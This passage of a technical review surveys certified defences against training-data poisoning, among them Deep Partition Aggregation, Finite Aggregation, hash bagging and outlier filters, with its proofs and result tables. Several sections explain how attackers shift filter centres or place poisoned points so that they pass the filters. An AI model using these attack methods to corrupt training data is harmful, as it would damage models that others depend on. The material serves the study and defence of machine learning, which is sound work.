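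Most of these defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy for larger radii. In the method of Jia and colleagues it is m, the size of each subsample. A larger m makes the base classifiers more accurate, but it also makes each subsample more likely to contain poison, so the curve starts higher and falls faster. For Levine and Feizi it is k, the number of disjoint partitions. With more partitions, one poisoned point controls a smaller share of the vote, but each base classifier has fewer images to learn from. Wang and colleagues retrained this defence on CIFAR-10 with two values of k:

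| Poisoned points r (symmetric difference) | k = 50 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.15% | 55.84% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |
| 50 | 0% | 13.55% |

The two curves cross somewhere between 10 and 20 poisoned points. The k = 50 curve must fall to zero beyond 25 points, because by then the attacker controls half the votes. The median is higher for k = 50 (9 against 5 in Levine and Feizi's experiments), but a defender who expects 20 insertions would be better off with k = 250. Choosing k = 250 lowers clean accuracy by 14 points, and even the 70% reached with k = 50 is well below the 89% that Krizhevsky's early network reached with no defence.

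The higher numbers in each row (70%, 46%, 34% and 14%) do not form the curve of any single classifier, because the defender must choose k before training, without knowing r. Rosenfeld and colleagues and Levine and Feizi draw a separate curve for each setting, so readers can see this choice. Single numbers in abstracts need more careful reading. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at r = 100, with subsamples of 100 images. Their default subsample size for MNIST is 30, and their comparison with earlier methods on MNIST 1/7 uses 50. For that comparison, they also set the earlier methods' parameters so that all the curves start at about the same clean accuracy. This is sensible, but it does not show what certified accuracy an earlier method could reach at r = 50 with lower clean accuracy.

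A claimed improvement of "up to" some number of points gives the gap at the radius where it is widest. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) add a second round of voting between the two leading labels. With the same number of trained networks, one version of their defence has a certified accuracy on MNIST 0.05 points lower than that of Wang and colleagues at r = 100 and 12.84 points higher at r = 500. They also report a slight loss of clean accuracy. Whether the new defence is better therefore depends on the attack the defender expects.

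### One attacker per image, or one for the whole test set

CA(r) treats each test image separately, so it allows the attacker a different poisoned training set for each one. An attacker who must use one training set for all test images may cause fewer misclassifications.

This invented example has two test images, a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 2. Four base classifiers, each trained on its own quarter of the data, vote as follows, with ties going to the smaller digit.

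| Test image | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| a 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Both predictions are correct, each with two votes against one for each of two other classes. Suppose the attacker inserts one poisoned point, which reaches one classifier and, in the worst case, controls all its votes. If it reaches A, the attacker can change A's vote on the first image to 7, and 7 wins with two votes. On the second image A already votes wrongly for 7, so the most the attacker can do is switch that vote to 9, which ties 9 with 2, and 2 wins the tie. A point that reaches B has the same effect on the two predictions, while one that reaches C or D can overturn the second prediction but not the first.

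Each image has a certified radius of 0, so the pointwise certified accuracy at r = 1 is 0%. But no single poisoned training set at r = 1 makes both predictions wrong, so the accuracy under attack is at least 50%, and this bound is the collective certified accuracy. At r = 2 the attacker can poison A and C and make both predictions wrong, so both measures are 0%.

Papers use different names for these two quantities. Wang and colleagues call the pointwise number the "certified fraction" and keep "certified accuracy" for the collective number, the lower bound on accuracy under one poisoned training set. Rezaei and colleagues also measure the certified fraction, though their abstract uses the term "certified accuracy". In most of the literature, unqualified "certified accuracy" means the pointwise number. The collective number is never lower than the pointwise one, because every image with a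 pointwise certificate is still classified correctly whichever single training set the attacker chooses.

Pointwise and collective certified accuracy are close for one poisoned point. With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a pointwise value of 67.85% and a collective value of 68.79%, with a clean accuracy of 70.15%. The pointwise certificates therefore do not rule out that an attacker might overturn any one of 230 correct predictions, but the collective certificate shows that the attacker can overturn at most 136 of them together. With 1,200 partitions of MNIST, both values were 95.71%. One poisoned point could overturn only four correct predictions on MNIST, and it could overturn all four at once.

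With 50 partitions and one poisoned point, there are 50 cases to check. With ten poisoned points, there are about 10 billion ways to choose which classifiers to affect, and checking them all is infeasible for larger budgets.

### Computing the collective bound

Chen and colleagues turn the search for the worst poisoned training set into an optimisation problem. Their setting is bagging, in which each of N base classifiers learns from its own subset of m training examples. They assume that the attacker fully controls any classifier whose subset contains a poisoned point. For an attacker who modifies existing examples, the problem is

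maximise the number of test images whose prediction can change
subject to Pᵢ ∈ {0, 1} for i = 1, …, n and P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ ≤ r

where Pᵢ = 1 means that the attacker modifies training example i. A choice of examples determines which classifiers the attacker controls, and the votes follow from that. If V(x, y) is the number of votes for label y on image x before the attack, and c is the winning label, then after the attack

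votes left for c = V(x, c) − (controlled classifiers that voted for c)
most votes for a rival y = V(x, y) + (controlled classifiers that did not vote for y)

The prediction can change if another class overtakes c, or ties with it and has the smaller class number. The same values P₁, …, Pₙ apply to all the test images, so the attacker makes a single choice for all of them. To obtain the collective certified accuracy, Chen and colleagues count changed predictions only among images that the classifier initially classifies correctly, subtract the maximum count from the number of correct predictions, and divide by T. With a single test image, the same problem yields the pointwise certificate.

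The bound is exact under these assumptions, because an attacker who controlled the votes of every affected classifier would reach the maximum. In practice, altering a few images rarely gives an attacker that much control, so the true worst case is probably milder.

The problem is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues split the test set into groups, solve the problem for each group and add up the maxima. This lets the attacker use a different training set for each group, which can only overstate the damage, so the result is still a lower bound on accuracy. Groups of one image give the pointwise certified accuracy, and a single group of all T images gives the exact collective one. For a fixed group size, the total time grows linearly with the number of images, but it grows exponentially with group size.

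### Hash bagging

Ordinary bagging draws its subsets at random, so a single training image can end up in several of them. With 50 subsets of 1,200 images from a training set of 60,000, an image appears in one subset on average, but about 27 images will appear in six or more. A few well-chosen images can therefore reach more than half of the 50 classifiers. No prediction can then be certified, because an attacker who controls those classifiers can outvote the rest on every test image.

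Chen and colleagues replace the random draw with hash functions, fixed rules that turn a training example into a number. Let g be n/m, rounded down. The first hash function splits the training set into g disjoint subsets, according to the remainder when each example's number is divided by g. If the defender wants more than g classifiers, a second hash function splits the same data again, and further functions are added as needed. With six images, subsets of three and three classifiers, g is 2, so the first function provides two subsets and the second provides the third.

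An inserted or deleted image then affects at most one classifier per hash function, and a modified image affects at most two. When one hash function is enough, the method is the same as that of Levine and Feizi. Hash bagging also makes the optimisation smaller, because its variables can represent the classifiers the attacker affects instead of the training images. With 50 classifiers, there are at most 2⁵⁰ combinations, compared with 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ for 60,000 training images. Test images whose lead is too large for the attack budget to overturn can be left out of the problem.

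The image experiments of Chen and colleagues use CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, and not the handwritten digits themselves. They state r, counted as the symmetric difference, as a percentage of the number of classifiers. This makes their columns easy to misread, since 10% means five poisoned points for an ensemble of 50 and ten for an ensemble of 100. These are their results for hash bagging with 50 classifiers, converted to numbers of points:

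| Dataset and budget | Pointwise | Collective, whole test set at once | Collective, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, r = 5 | 86.35% | 87.19% | 87.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST, r = 10 | 82.46% | 83.27% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 5 | 58.64% | 59.85% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 10 | 47.05% | 48.48% | 51.13% |

Solving for the whole test set at once should give the highest number, but in three of the four rows it does not, because the solver is limited to two seconds per image. It runs out of time on the large problem and returns a conservative bound, but gets closer to the true maximum on small groups. The exact collective values are therefore at least as high as the best number in each row, but how much higher is unknown. On two non-image datasets with two classes each, the solver finished, and the largest number of predictions an attacker could change was about 5% to 30% smaller than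 the pointwise certificates implied. The difference generally shrank as the budget grew, because an attacker with more points is more likely to find one training set that overturns nearly all the vulnerable predictions.

Hash bagging raised certified accuracy much more than the collective calculation did. On CIFAR-10, with 50 classifiers and a budget of 5%, ordinary bagging had a pointwise certified accuracy of 26.21% and a collective certified accuracy of 33.35%. Hash bagging raised the pointwise figure to 63.05%. At a budget of 10%, ordinary bagging's certified accuracy was zero by both measures.

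Chen and colleagues conclude that their certificates for ordinary bagging are stronger than the probabilistic ones of Jia and colleagues, but their Fashion-MNIST results only partly support this. At a budget of 5%, the collective certified accuracy is 75% and the probabilistic certified accuracy is 68%. At 10%, the collective accuracy is zero, while the probabilistic accuracy is still 66%. The two proofs apply to different classifiers. Jia and colleagues certify the vote over all the subsamples that could be drawn, in which every training image appears equally often. Chen and colleagues certify the vote over the 50 subsets that the defender actually drew, and an attacker who knows these subsets can pick out the images that appear most often.

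A collective certificate, like a bound on average error, does not identify which predictions are safe, and the safe predictions may differ from attack to attack. It also applies only to a particular list of test images. Chen and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could use as this list each batch of images it labels together, or all the images it has labelled so far.

### The same terms for altered test images

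The terms "certified radius" and "certified accuracy" were used earlier in research on attacks that alter the test image rather than the training data. In that research, the radius is a distance, usually the ℓ2 distance by which a test image can change without altering the prediction. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 therefore has a different meaning from certified accuracy at r = 5 poisoned points, although the formula is the same.

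*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) uses poisoned training data to attack a defence whose certificates cover small changes to the test image. The defence classifies many copies of that image, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label. The attack makes faint changes to the pixels of the training images in one class, the 8s in MNIST or the ships in CIFAR-10, and leaves the labels unchanged. For classifiers trained on noisy copies of the images, at the lowest noise level tested, the average certified radius of the ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06. The "approximate certified accuracy", the share of images with a correct prediction and a radius above zero, fell from 86% to 27%. Both figures come from 500 test images of the target class, and misclassified images count as radius 0 in the average.

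After the attack, each certified radius is still valid for the classifier trained on the poisoned data. However, that classifier has smaller radii than one trained on clean data would have had, and this kind of certificate does not limit how much smaller an attacker can make them.

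## Bounding the error of a classifier that removes outliers

Certified accuracy is computed from guarantees for individual images. Steinhardt and colleagues instead bound the average error of an SVM trained on sanitised data, which is what remains after a filter removes outliers from the n clean images and εn inserted points.

### The sphere and the slab

The filter starts from the centre of each class, which is the average of all its images, pixel by pixel. For MNIST 1/7 the two centres look like a blurry 1 and a blurry 7. If μ_y is the centre of class y and μ_−y the centre of the other class, a training image x with label y passes the filter when it meets two conditions:

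sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ a_y
slab: |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ b_y

The sphere limits the straight-line distance from the image to the centre of its labelled class. This test is crude in 784 dimensions because an image can lie at an ordinary distance from its centre and still be displaced in the direction that separates 1s from 7s. The slab therefore measures displacement only along the line between the two centres. The defender chooses the thresholds a_y and b_y, for instance so that the filter removes 30% of the data.

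The feasible set F consists of all labelled images that would pass the outlier filter. A poisoned point outside F has no effect, since the defender never trains on it.

The filter's strength depends heavily on where the centres come from. Steinhardt and colleagues first study an "oracle" defender who knows the true centres, so the attacker's insertions cannot change F. No real defender knows the true centres, but if even the oracle is vulnerable, a real defender probably is too.

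### From test loss to one worst point

A bound on the average hinge loss is also a bound on the error, because a misclassified image has a hinge loss of at least 1. If the average hinge loss on new images is at most 0.07, at most 7% of them are misclassified.

In the attacker's nested problem, the attacker maximises the test loss while the defender minimises the training loss. Steinhardt and colleagues get both sides to fight over the same quantity. Let D be the clean set, P the set of poisoned points, L(θ; S) the total hinge loss of the model θ over a set S, and θ̂ the model that the defender ends up with. Then

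```
test loss of θ̂  ≈  L(θ̂; D) / n
                ≤  L(θ̂; D ∪ (P ∩ F)) / n
                ≈  min over θ of  L(θ; D ∪ (P ∩ F)) / n
```

The first line replaces the loss on new images with the average loss on the clean training images. The second adds the loss on the poisoned points that passed the filter. Hinge loss is never negative, so this inequality always holds. The last line assumes that the defender trains on all of the clean data, although the filter also removes some clean images. Under that assumption, the defender's model minimises the quantity on the right.

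The attacker then chooses the poisoned points that make this minimum as large as possible, which gives the minimax value

M = max over P ⊆ F of min over θ of L(θ; D ∪ P) / n

Computing M directly would mean choosing thousands of poisoned points jointly, but swapping the maximum and the minimum gives an upper bound on M. In M, the attacker chooses the points first and the defender responds with a model. After the swap, the defender commits to a model first, so the attacker can tailor the points to that model, and the loss can only go up or stay the same.

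The swap makes the attacker's task easy. Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss regardless of the others, so the attacker can do no better than to find the feasible point with the highest loss and insert it εn times. The bound becomes

M ≤ U(θ) = L(θ; D) / n + ε · (highest loss of θ on any point in F)

The bound is valid for every θ, though a poor choice makes it high. The remaining step is to search for a θ that makes U small.

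In the invented stroke-length data, the clean 1s have strokes of 1, 2 and 3 pixels, the clean 7s have strokes of 7, 8 and 9, and the filter keeps images within 3 pixels of their class centre (2 or 8). Take the classifier with the score (length − 5)/2, where a positive score means 7. Its hinge loss is zero on all six clean images. The worst feasible point is a 5-pixel stroke with either label, which has a score of 0 and a loss of 1. For one insertion, ε is 1/6, so U = 0 + 1/6, and at most one of the six clean images can be misclassified. Without the filter, a 22-pixel stroke labelled "1" would have a loss of 9.5. U would then be about 1.6, which is no use as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

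One insertion at 5 pixels does no harm here, because an SVM can move its boundary to 6 and fit all seven images. The swap gave the attacker an advantage that it cannot use with a single point. With ten copies of each clean image and ten insertions, the attacker can place five "1"s and five "7"s at 5 pixels. No classifier fits both groups, and the average loss does reach 1/6. But all of that loss comes from the poisoned images, and the clean ones are still classified correctly. So even when U equals M, U can overstate the increase in test error.

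### The algorithm and its matching attack

The search for a good θ is a short loop. It begins with all weights at zero and runs for εn rounds, about 3,900 for MNIST 1/7 at 30% poison. In each round the algorithm

1. finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ;
2. computes U(θ) and keeps the lowest value so far, U*;
3. adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that point, and shrinks θ if its length exceeds a limit ρ.

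For an SVM, finding the worst point means minimising y θ·x within the sphere and the slab, once for each label. Standard solvers can do this quickly.

The loop yields the upper bound U*, and the εn points it finds along the way form a candidate attack. Training on the clean data plus these points gives a loss that some attacker can certainly achieve, so it cannot exceed M. The true value of M then lies between two numbers that the experimenter can compute:

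loss under the candidate attack ≤ M ≤ U*

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the bound and the loss their attack achieves is at most the algorithm's average regret. In online learning, regret is the amount by which the total loss over all rounds exceeds that of the best single θ in hindsight. With a suitable step size, average regret shrinks roughly as 1/√(εn), so the gap is small on a large dataset. The looseness of most certificates is unknown until someone finds a good attack, but here the proof supplies one. However, this attack is close to optimal only for M, which is a stand-in for the test loss.

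### Where the certificate is approximate

The two "≈" signs in the derivation are the assumptions on which everything rests.

One is that the model's loss on clean training images is close to its loss on new images. An attacker could try to break this by inducing overfitting. Steinhardt and colleagues answer that limiting the length of θ rules such attacks out, and cite a theorem under which the difference is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

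c · (√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n))

where c is the largest allowed length of θ times the largest length of an image vector. An SVM needs scores of about 1 to reach a low hinge loss, so c is at least about 1. At 99% confidence, the allowance for overfitting is then at least 3 percentage points on MNIST 1/7 and 8 on Dogfish, which has only 1,800 training images. The published bounds of 7% and 10% do not include it. Theorems of this type are usually very pessimistic, and the real difference is probably much smaller, but for Dogfish the formal argument leaves little of the guarantee standing.

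The other assumption is that removing clean outliers barely changes the model. Tighter thresholds shrink F, and so lower the worst loss in U, but they also remove more unusual clean images. Some of these will lie near the boundary, where an SVM is most sensitive to its data, so it is unclear whether the assumption holds for a filter that removes 30% of the images.

The bound U includes the clean loss L(θ; D), so only someone with the clean data can compute it. A developer can still run the method on known image datasets to gain some confidence in a filter before deploying it elsewhere.

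### Results with the true centres

On both image datasets, the candidate attack's training loss matched the upper bound, which stayed below 0.1 even with 30% added poison. Steinhardt and colleagues also tried two simpler attacks, one that moved the poisoned points by gradient descent and one that inserted copies of clean points with the opposite label, but both were less effective. Test error was at most 4% and the certified bounds were 7% and 10%, so a cleverer attacker could add only a few more percentage points of error if the two assumptions hold.

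Except at small budgets, the SVM fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly. Unlike in the stroke-length example, the loss on these points therefore added little to the bound, which is why the bound was so close to what the attack achieved.

The same oracle filter did badly on text. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews, each represented by which of 89,527 words it contains. Inserting 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The gap between the attack and the upper bound was also wide, partly because the bound ignores the fact that real word counts are whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the filter's weakness to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart, whereas the 1s and 7s are well separated.

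The sphere and slab filters did well on images, so *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, a 2020 paper on models that predict numbers, seems too quick to dismiss both as not viable because of the IMDB result. A more serious objection to the filters is that these results depend on the true centres.

### When the attacker can move the centres

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. Suppose the two classes start the same size and the attacker puts all the poison into one of them. At ε = 0.3, poisoned points make up 38% of that class, so its estimated centre moves 38% of the way to their mean. At ε = 0.05, it moves 9% of the way.

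Moving a centre also rotates the slab, because the slab's direction is the line between the two centres. In Steinhardt and colleagues' attack on MNIST 1/7, nearly all the poison sits at one location, far on the wrong side of the opposite class. The oracle filter would have removed it, but the estimated filter has rotated enough to let it through, and the sphere alone is too loose to stop it.

| Dataset | Centres | Added poison | Highest test error found | Certified bound |
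|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | true | 30% | 4% or less | 7% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 4% or less | 10% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 23% | none useful |
| MNIST 1/7 | estimated | 30% | 40% | none useful |
| Dogfish | estimated | 30% | 22% | none useful |

An error of 40% on a two-class problem is close to random guessing. The classifier, the images and the number of poisoned points are the same as in the first row, so the 7% bound depended on information that the attacker could not change.

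With at most 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues still certify both image datasets. For MNIST 1/7 the training loss stays at or below 0.12, which on its own would allow an error of up to 12%. This guarantee is weaker than the oracle's, even though it covers only a sixth as much poison. The worst attack no longer places all its poison at a single point, but they show that it needs at most four distinct points. For any given division of the poison among the four, they can solve for the most damaging locations. The calculation is also less reliable than the oracle's, because they search over the divisions by random sampling, which could miss the worst one.

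A defender could avoid this problem by fitting the filter on data the attacker never reached. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes this for models that keep learning from a stream. A clean starting set fixes the filter's centres and thresholds, and the attacker knows the filter but cannot alter it. This makes the oracle filter feasible, provided that the starting set is clean. *SAGE* (2026) warns that trusted sets of the size such defences need are likely to be contaminated, and that this contamination is enough to break the defences.

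### Later attacks on outlier filters

Koh and colleagues (2018; journal version 2022) tested a wider range of filters under a more realistic budget of 3%. Besides the sphere and the slab, they used filters that discard points with a high loss under a preliminary model, points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and points that a low-dimensional summary of the data reproduces badly. They fitted every filter to the poisoned data, and each removed 5% of it, more than the attacker had added.

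Each attack's score is the error it caused against the filter that defended best. The attack on the spam classifier therefore raised its error from 3% to at least 24% against each of the five filters, using one poisoned training set. On all ten digits of MNIST, 3% poison (1,800 images) raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the sphere filter. The same percentage barely changed the error on MNIST 1/7, so the certificate for those two digits does not carry over even to the full MNIST dataset.

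These results do not contradict the earlier bounds. Koh and colleagues point out that their attacks did the most damage on the text datasets, which the 2017 method could not certify. The result on Dogfish comes closest to contradicting the bounds. Their attacks reached 8% error there with 3% poison, twice the highest error that the 2017 attacks caused against the oracle with 30% poison. The filters differ, so this does not directly test the 10% bound. But the many features of Dogfish may let an attacker exploit overfitting, which would violate the first assumption of the certificate.

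The 2017 candidate attack was easy to stop with a filter it was not designed to evade. On the spam data, a slightly improved version caused only 10% error when the defender filtered by loss, because its points fitted the final model badly. The redesigned attack caused 23.7% error. Results vary even more on MNIST 1/7 at ε = 0.3. One of Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the error by 1.1 points, or by 7.5 points when it accounted for how the filter would shift, while the specialised 2017 attack had raised it by 39 points. A defender who tested only the weakest of these attacks would have greatly overestimated the filter. Koh and colleagues suggest that poor tuning may explain their lower figures.

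Even without access to the test set, the strongest attack on the spam data produced 19% error. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights more heavily, generally hurt a defender using the sphere filter because it made it harder for the SVM to fit both the poisoned and the clean points. The certificate, however, relies on short weight vectors to keep training and test loss close. A smaller limit ρ on their length makes the bound's first approximation safer but leaves fewer models to choose from, so the minimum of U cannot fall.

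### Whether a better filter would help

Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors will solve the problem. Even a defender with a perfect model of clean data would be judging points one at a time, and for many ordinary distributions, including high-dimensional Gaussians, an attacker can skew the averages using points that are each plausible. They attribute part of the problem to the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. If the defender could directly minimise the number of training errors, an attacker who controlled 3% of the data could add only about 3 percentage points of training error, but finding that minimum is computationally hard in general.

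They saw more promise in robust estimation, which tries to estimate averages reliably from contaminated data. One such method, SEVER, repeatedly removes the points that most influence the model and refits it. Koh and colleagues suggested attacking it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) attacks SEVER on models that predict numbers, and reports that it and two other leading defences fail when the attacker keeps the poisoned points close to the clean distribution.

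Image filters have moved from pixels to the features inside a trained network. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes one, SPECTRE, that first makes a robust estimate of the clean data's mean and spread, to address the weakness that let an attacker shift the centres on MNIST 1/7. Results on CIFAR-10 are still discouraging. According to *SAGE*, none of five filtering criteria isolated clean images precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. These filters also tend to discard a lot of clean data.

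Some later work on guarantees for linear models covers single predictions. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many training labels an attacker must change to alter the prediction for one chosen test point. They prove that finding the exact number is NP-complete, and compute lower and upper bounds instead.

The 2017 argument does not apply to neural networks. It assumes that training finds the θ with the lowest loss, which is reasonable for an SVM because its loss is convex and has no local minima worse than the global one. A network's loss is not convex, and Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, where the loss is higher than M and the upper bound no longer applies.

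## Voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data

A defender can limit how many classifiers each image affects, even without knowing which images are poisoned. In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), Levine and Feizi train many networks on separate parts of the data and classify images by the networks' vote. Their proof does not require an outlier filter or a convex loss, so it covers neural networks, which the 2017 error bound does not.

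### One example, one vote

As in hash bagging, a hash function assigns each training example to one of k partitions. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. With k = 1,200, an image whose pixel values add up to 25,000 goes to partition 1,000. The defender trains one network on each partition, and the label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the tied class with the lowest index.

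The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead put the first 50 images in the file into one partition, the next 50 into another, and so on, an attacker could change all 1,200 partitions by inserting one image at the front, which would push an image across every boundary. With the pixel sum, the inserted image lands in one partition and no other image moves. The attacker can choose that partition by adjusting the image's brightness, but the proof holds even for the worst choice.

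Let V_c be the number of networks that vote for class c on a given test image when the training set is clean, and W_c the number after the attack. Suppose c wins the clean vote and the attacker makes r insertions or deletions. Each of them changes one partition, so at least k − r networks are the same as before. The winner therefore loses at most r votes, and any rival j gains at most r:

W_c ≥ V_c − r
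W_j ≤ V_j + r

Class c still wins if W_c ≥ W_j + 1[j < c] for every rival j. The last term is there because a rival with a smaller class number would win a tie. The two inequalities guarantee this whenever V_c − V_j − 1[j < c] is at least 2r, so the certified radius is

r* = ⌊(V_c − max over j ≠ c of (V_j + 1[j < c])) / 2⌋

where ⌊…⌋ means rounding down. Suppose that 50 networks cast 30 votes for class 3, 12 for class 1, and four each for classes 5 and 8. Class 1 would win a tie against class 3, so its 12 votes count as 13, and the radius is ⌊(30 − 13)/2⌋ = 8. Eight changed votes leave class 3 ahead by 22 to 20. A ninth makes it 21 each, and class 1 wins.

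The radius is measured by symmetric difference, so modifying an image counts as two changes. The modified image may well have a different pixel sum and so move to another partition. A label flip also has a symmetric difference of 2, but it doesn't change the pixel sum, so it affects only one vote. With this hash, the same proof therefore covers r* label flips rather than r*/2.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also includes backdoors among the attacks that voting defences cover, provided the trigger would not fool a classifier trained on clean data.

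### Why training has to be repeatable

The proof assumes that an unchanged partition always produces the same network. Ordinary training starts from random weights and reads the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data can give different votes, which would invalidate the comparison between the clean and the poisoned vote. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the random seeds. They also sort each partition before training, because shuffling the file could otherwise alter every network.

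Each network's random seed is its partition's number, so that the networks start from different weights and make less similar mistakes. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, this raised clean accuracy only slightly, from 95.33% with a single shared seed to 95.85%.

Anything computed from the whole training set can also invalidate the proof. Levine and Feizi built on code that rescaled images using constants from the full training set, even when training on a small subset. One inserted image would shift those constants slightly and affect all k networks. Levine and Feizi therefore recalculated the constants within each partition.

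### Choosing the number of partitions

No radius can exceed k/2, so a larger k raises the ceiling but leaves each network with fewer images. Levine and Feizi report these results, where the median radius is the largest r at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%:

| Dataset | k | Images per partition | Average accuracy of one network | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
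| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

At least half of the MNIST test images are provably safe against more than 500 insertions or deletions, while on CIFAR-10 the equivalent figure is nine insertions or deletions. An MNIST network trained on only 20 images is wrong about half the time, but the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so the right digit usually still gets the most votes. Going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions on MNIST lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises the median radius by 61. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions raises the maximum possible radius from 25 to 125, but the networks become so much less accurate that the median radius falls.

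The computation is manageable at this scale. Training the 1,200 MNIST networks one after another takes about 6.6 hours on a single graphics processor, and they can also be trained in parallel. The defender then has to run all of them on every test image. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lists this among the substantial drawbacks of voting defences, along with storing the models and needing potentially thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

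### When the attacker can change only labels

If the attacker can only flip labels, the defender can trust the images. In the semi-supervised version of the defence (SS-DPA), Levine and Feizi first train a feature extractor on all the training images without their labels. For MNIST they use RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 they use SimCLR, which learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Each base classifier then learns from these shared features and the labels in its own partition.

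A flipped label still affects only one vote, because the feature extractor is trained without labels. The same design would be unsafe against an attacker who can insert images, since one inserted image could alter the features that every classifier uses.

| Dataset | k | Average accuracy of one classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median radius (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
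| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

The best median on MNIST is over 600 label flips, more than three times that of Rosenfeld and colleagues' earlier defence. On CIFAR-10 the best median is over 300 label flips, more than twice that of the earlier defence.

Trusted images help far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. With 50 labelled images, a CIFAR-10 classifier is right 76% of the time if it can use the shared features and 23% if it has to learn from those images alone. With k = 50 and k = 250 partitions, the median radius is at or just below its maximum of k/2, so the vote is almost unanimous on at least half of the test images. Using more partitions is therefore worthwhile, since it raises that maximum, and going from 50 to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by less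 than two percentage points.

Trusted images can also be split more evenly. Levine and Feizi sort all the images by pixel values and assign them to partitions in turn, so the partitions differ in size by at most one image. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, this raised the median radius to 645, from 606 with the hash. The method would fail against insertions, because a new image would shift every image after it in the sorted list.

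On MNIST 1/7, Levine and Feizi gave each partition only one label. A clustering algorithm first sorts the unlabelled images into two groups, and each label counts as one vote on which group contains the 1s. The clean accuracy is 95.5%, and every correctly classified image has the same radius of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. This result depends on the two digits being distinct enough for an algorithm to separate them without labels.

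### Finite Aggregation

DPA's certificate treats every poisoned point as if it could take a vote from the winner and give it to the strongest rival. In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues use each example several times, which allows a more precise estimate of what one point can do. The procedure is:

1. A hash splits the training set into kd small buckets, where d is a whole number that the defender chooses.
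2. A fixed rule sends each bucket to d of kd subsets, so that each subset receives d buckets.
3. The defender trains one network on each subset, and the kd networks vote.

For CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this gives 1,600 buckets of about 31 images and 1,600 subsets of about 1,000 images. Each network trains on as much data as in DPA with k = 50, and a poisoned image is still in the training data of one network in 50. The method is the same as DPA when d = 1.

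The difference is that a poisoned image now reaches d networks that may disagree. If one of them voted for the winner c, switching it to rival j closes the gap by two votes. If it voted for some third class, the gap closes by one, and if it already voted for j, the attacker gains nothing. The most that poisoning bucket b can do is therefore

w_b = sum, over the d networks that use bucket b, of (1 + 1[votes for c] − 1[votes for j])

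The prediction is certified against r insertions or deletions if, for every rival j,

sum of the r largest w_b ≤ V_c − V_j − 1[j < c]

Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a picture of a cat. In DPA, six networks cast three votes for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned point can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and tie the two at 2 to 2. In Finite Aggregation with d = 2, twelve networks cast six votes for cat and two each for dog, deer and bird. Each bucket feeds two neighbouring networks, only one of which votes for cat. One poisoned point can therefore remove at most one cat vote and add at most two dog votes, so cat still wins by 5 to 4.

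The gains in certified accuracy over DPA with the same k reach 3.05 percentage points on MNIST (k = 1,200, r = 300) and 3.87 on CIFAR-10 (k = 50, r = 10), both with d = 32. Small values of d improve it little. With d = 3 and k = 250 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is within 0.3 points of DPA's and sometimes below it. Clean accuracy hardly changes, because each network still trains on the same amount of data.

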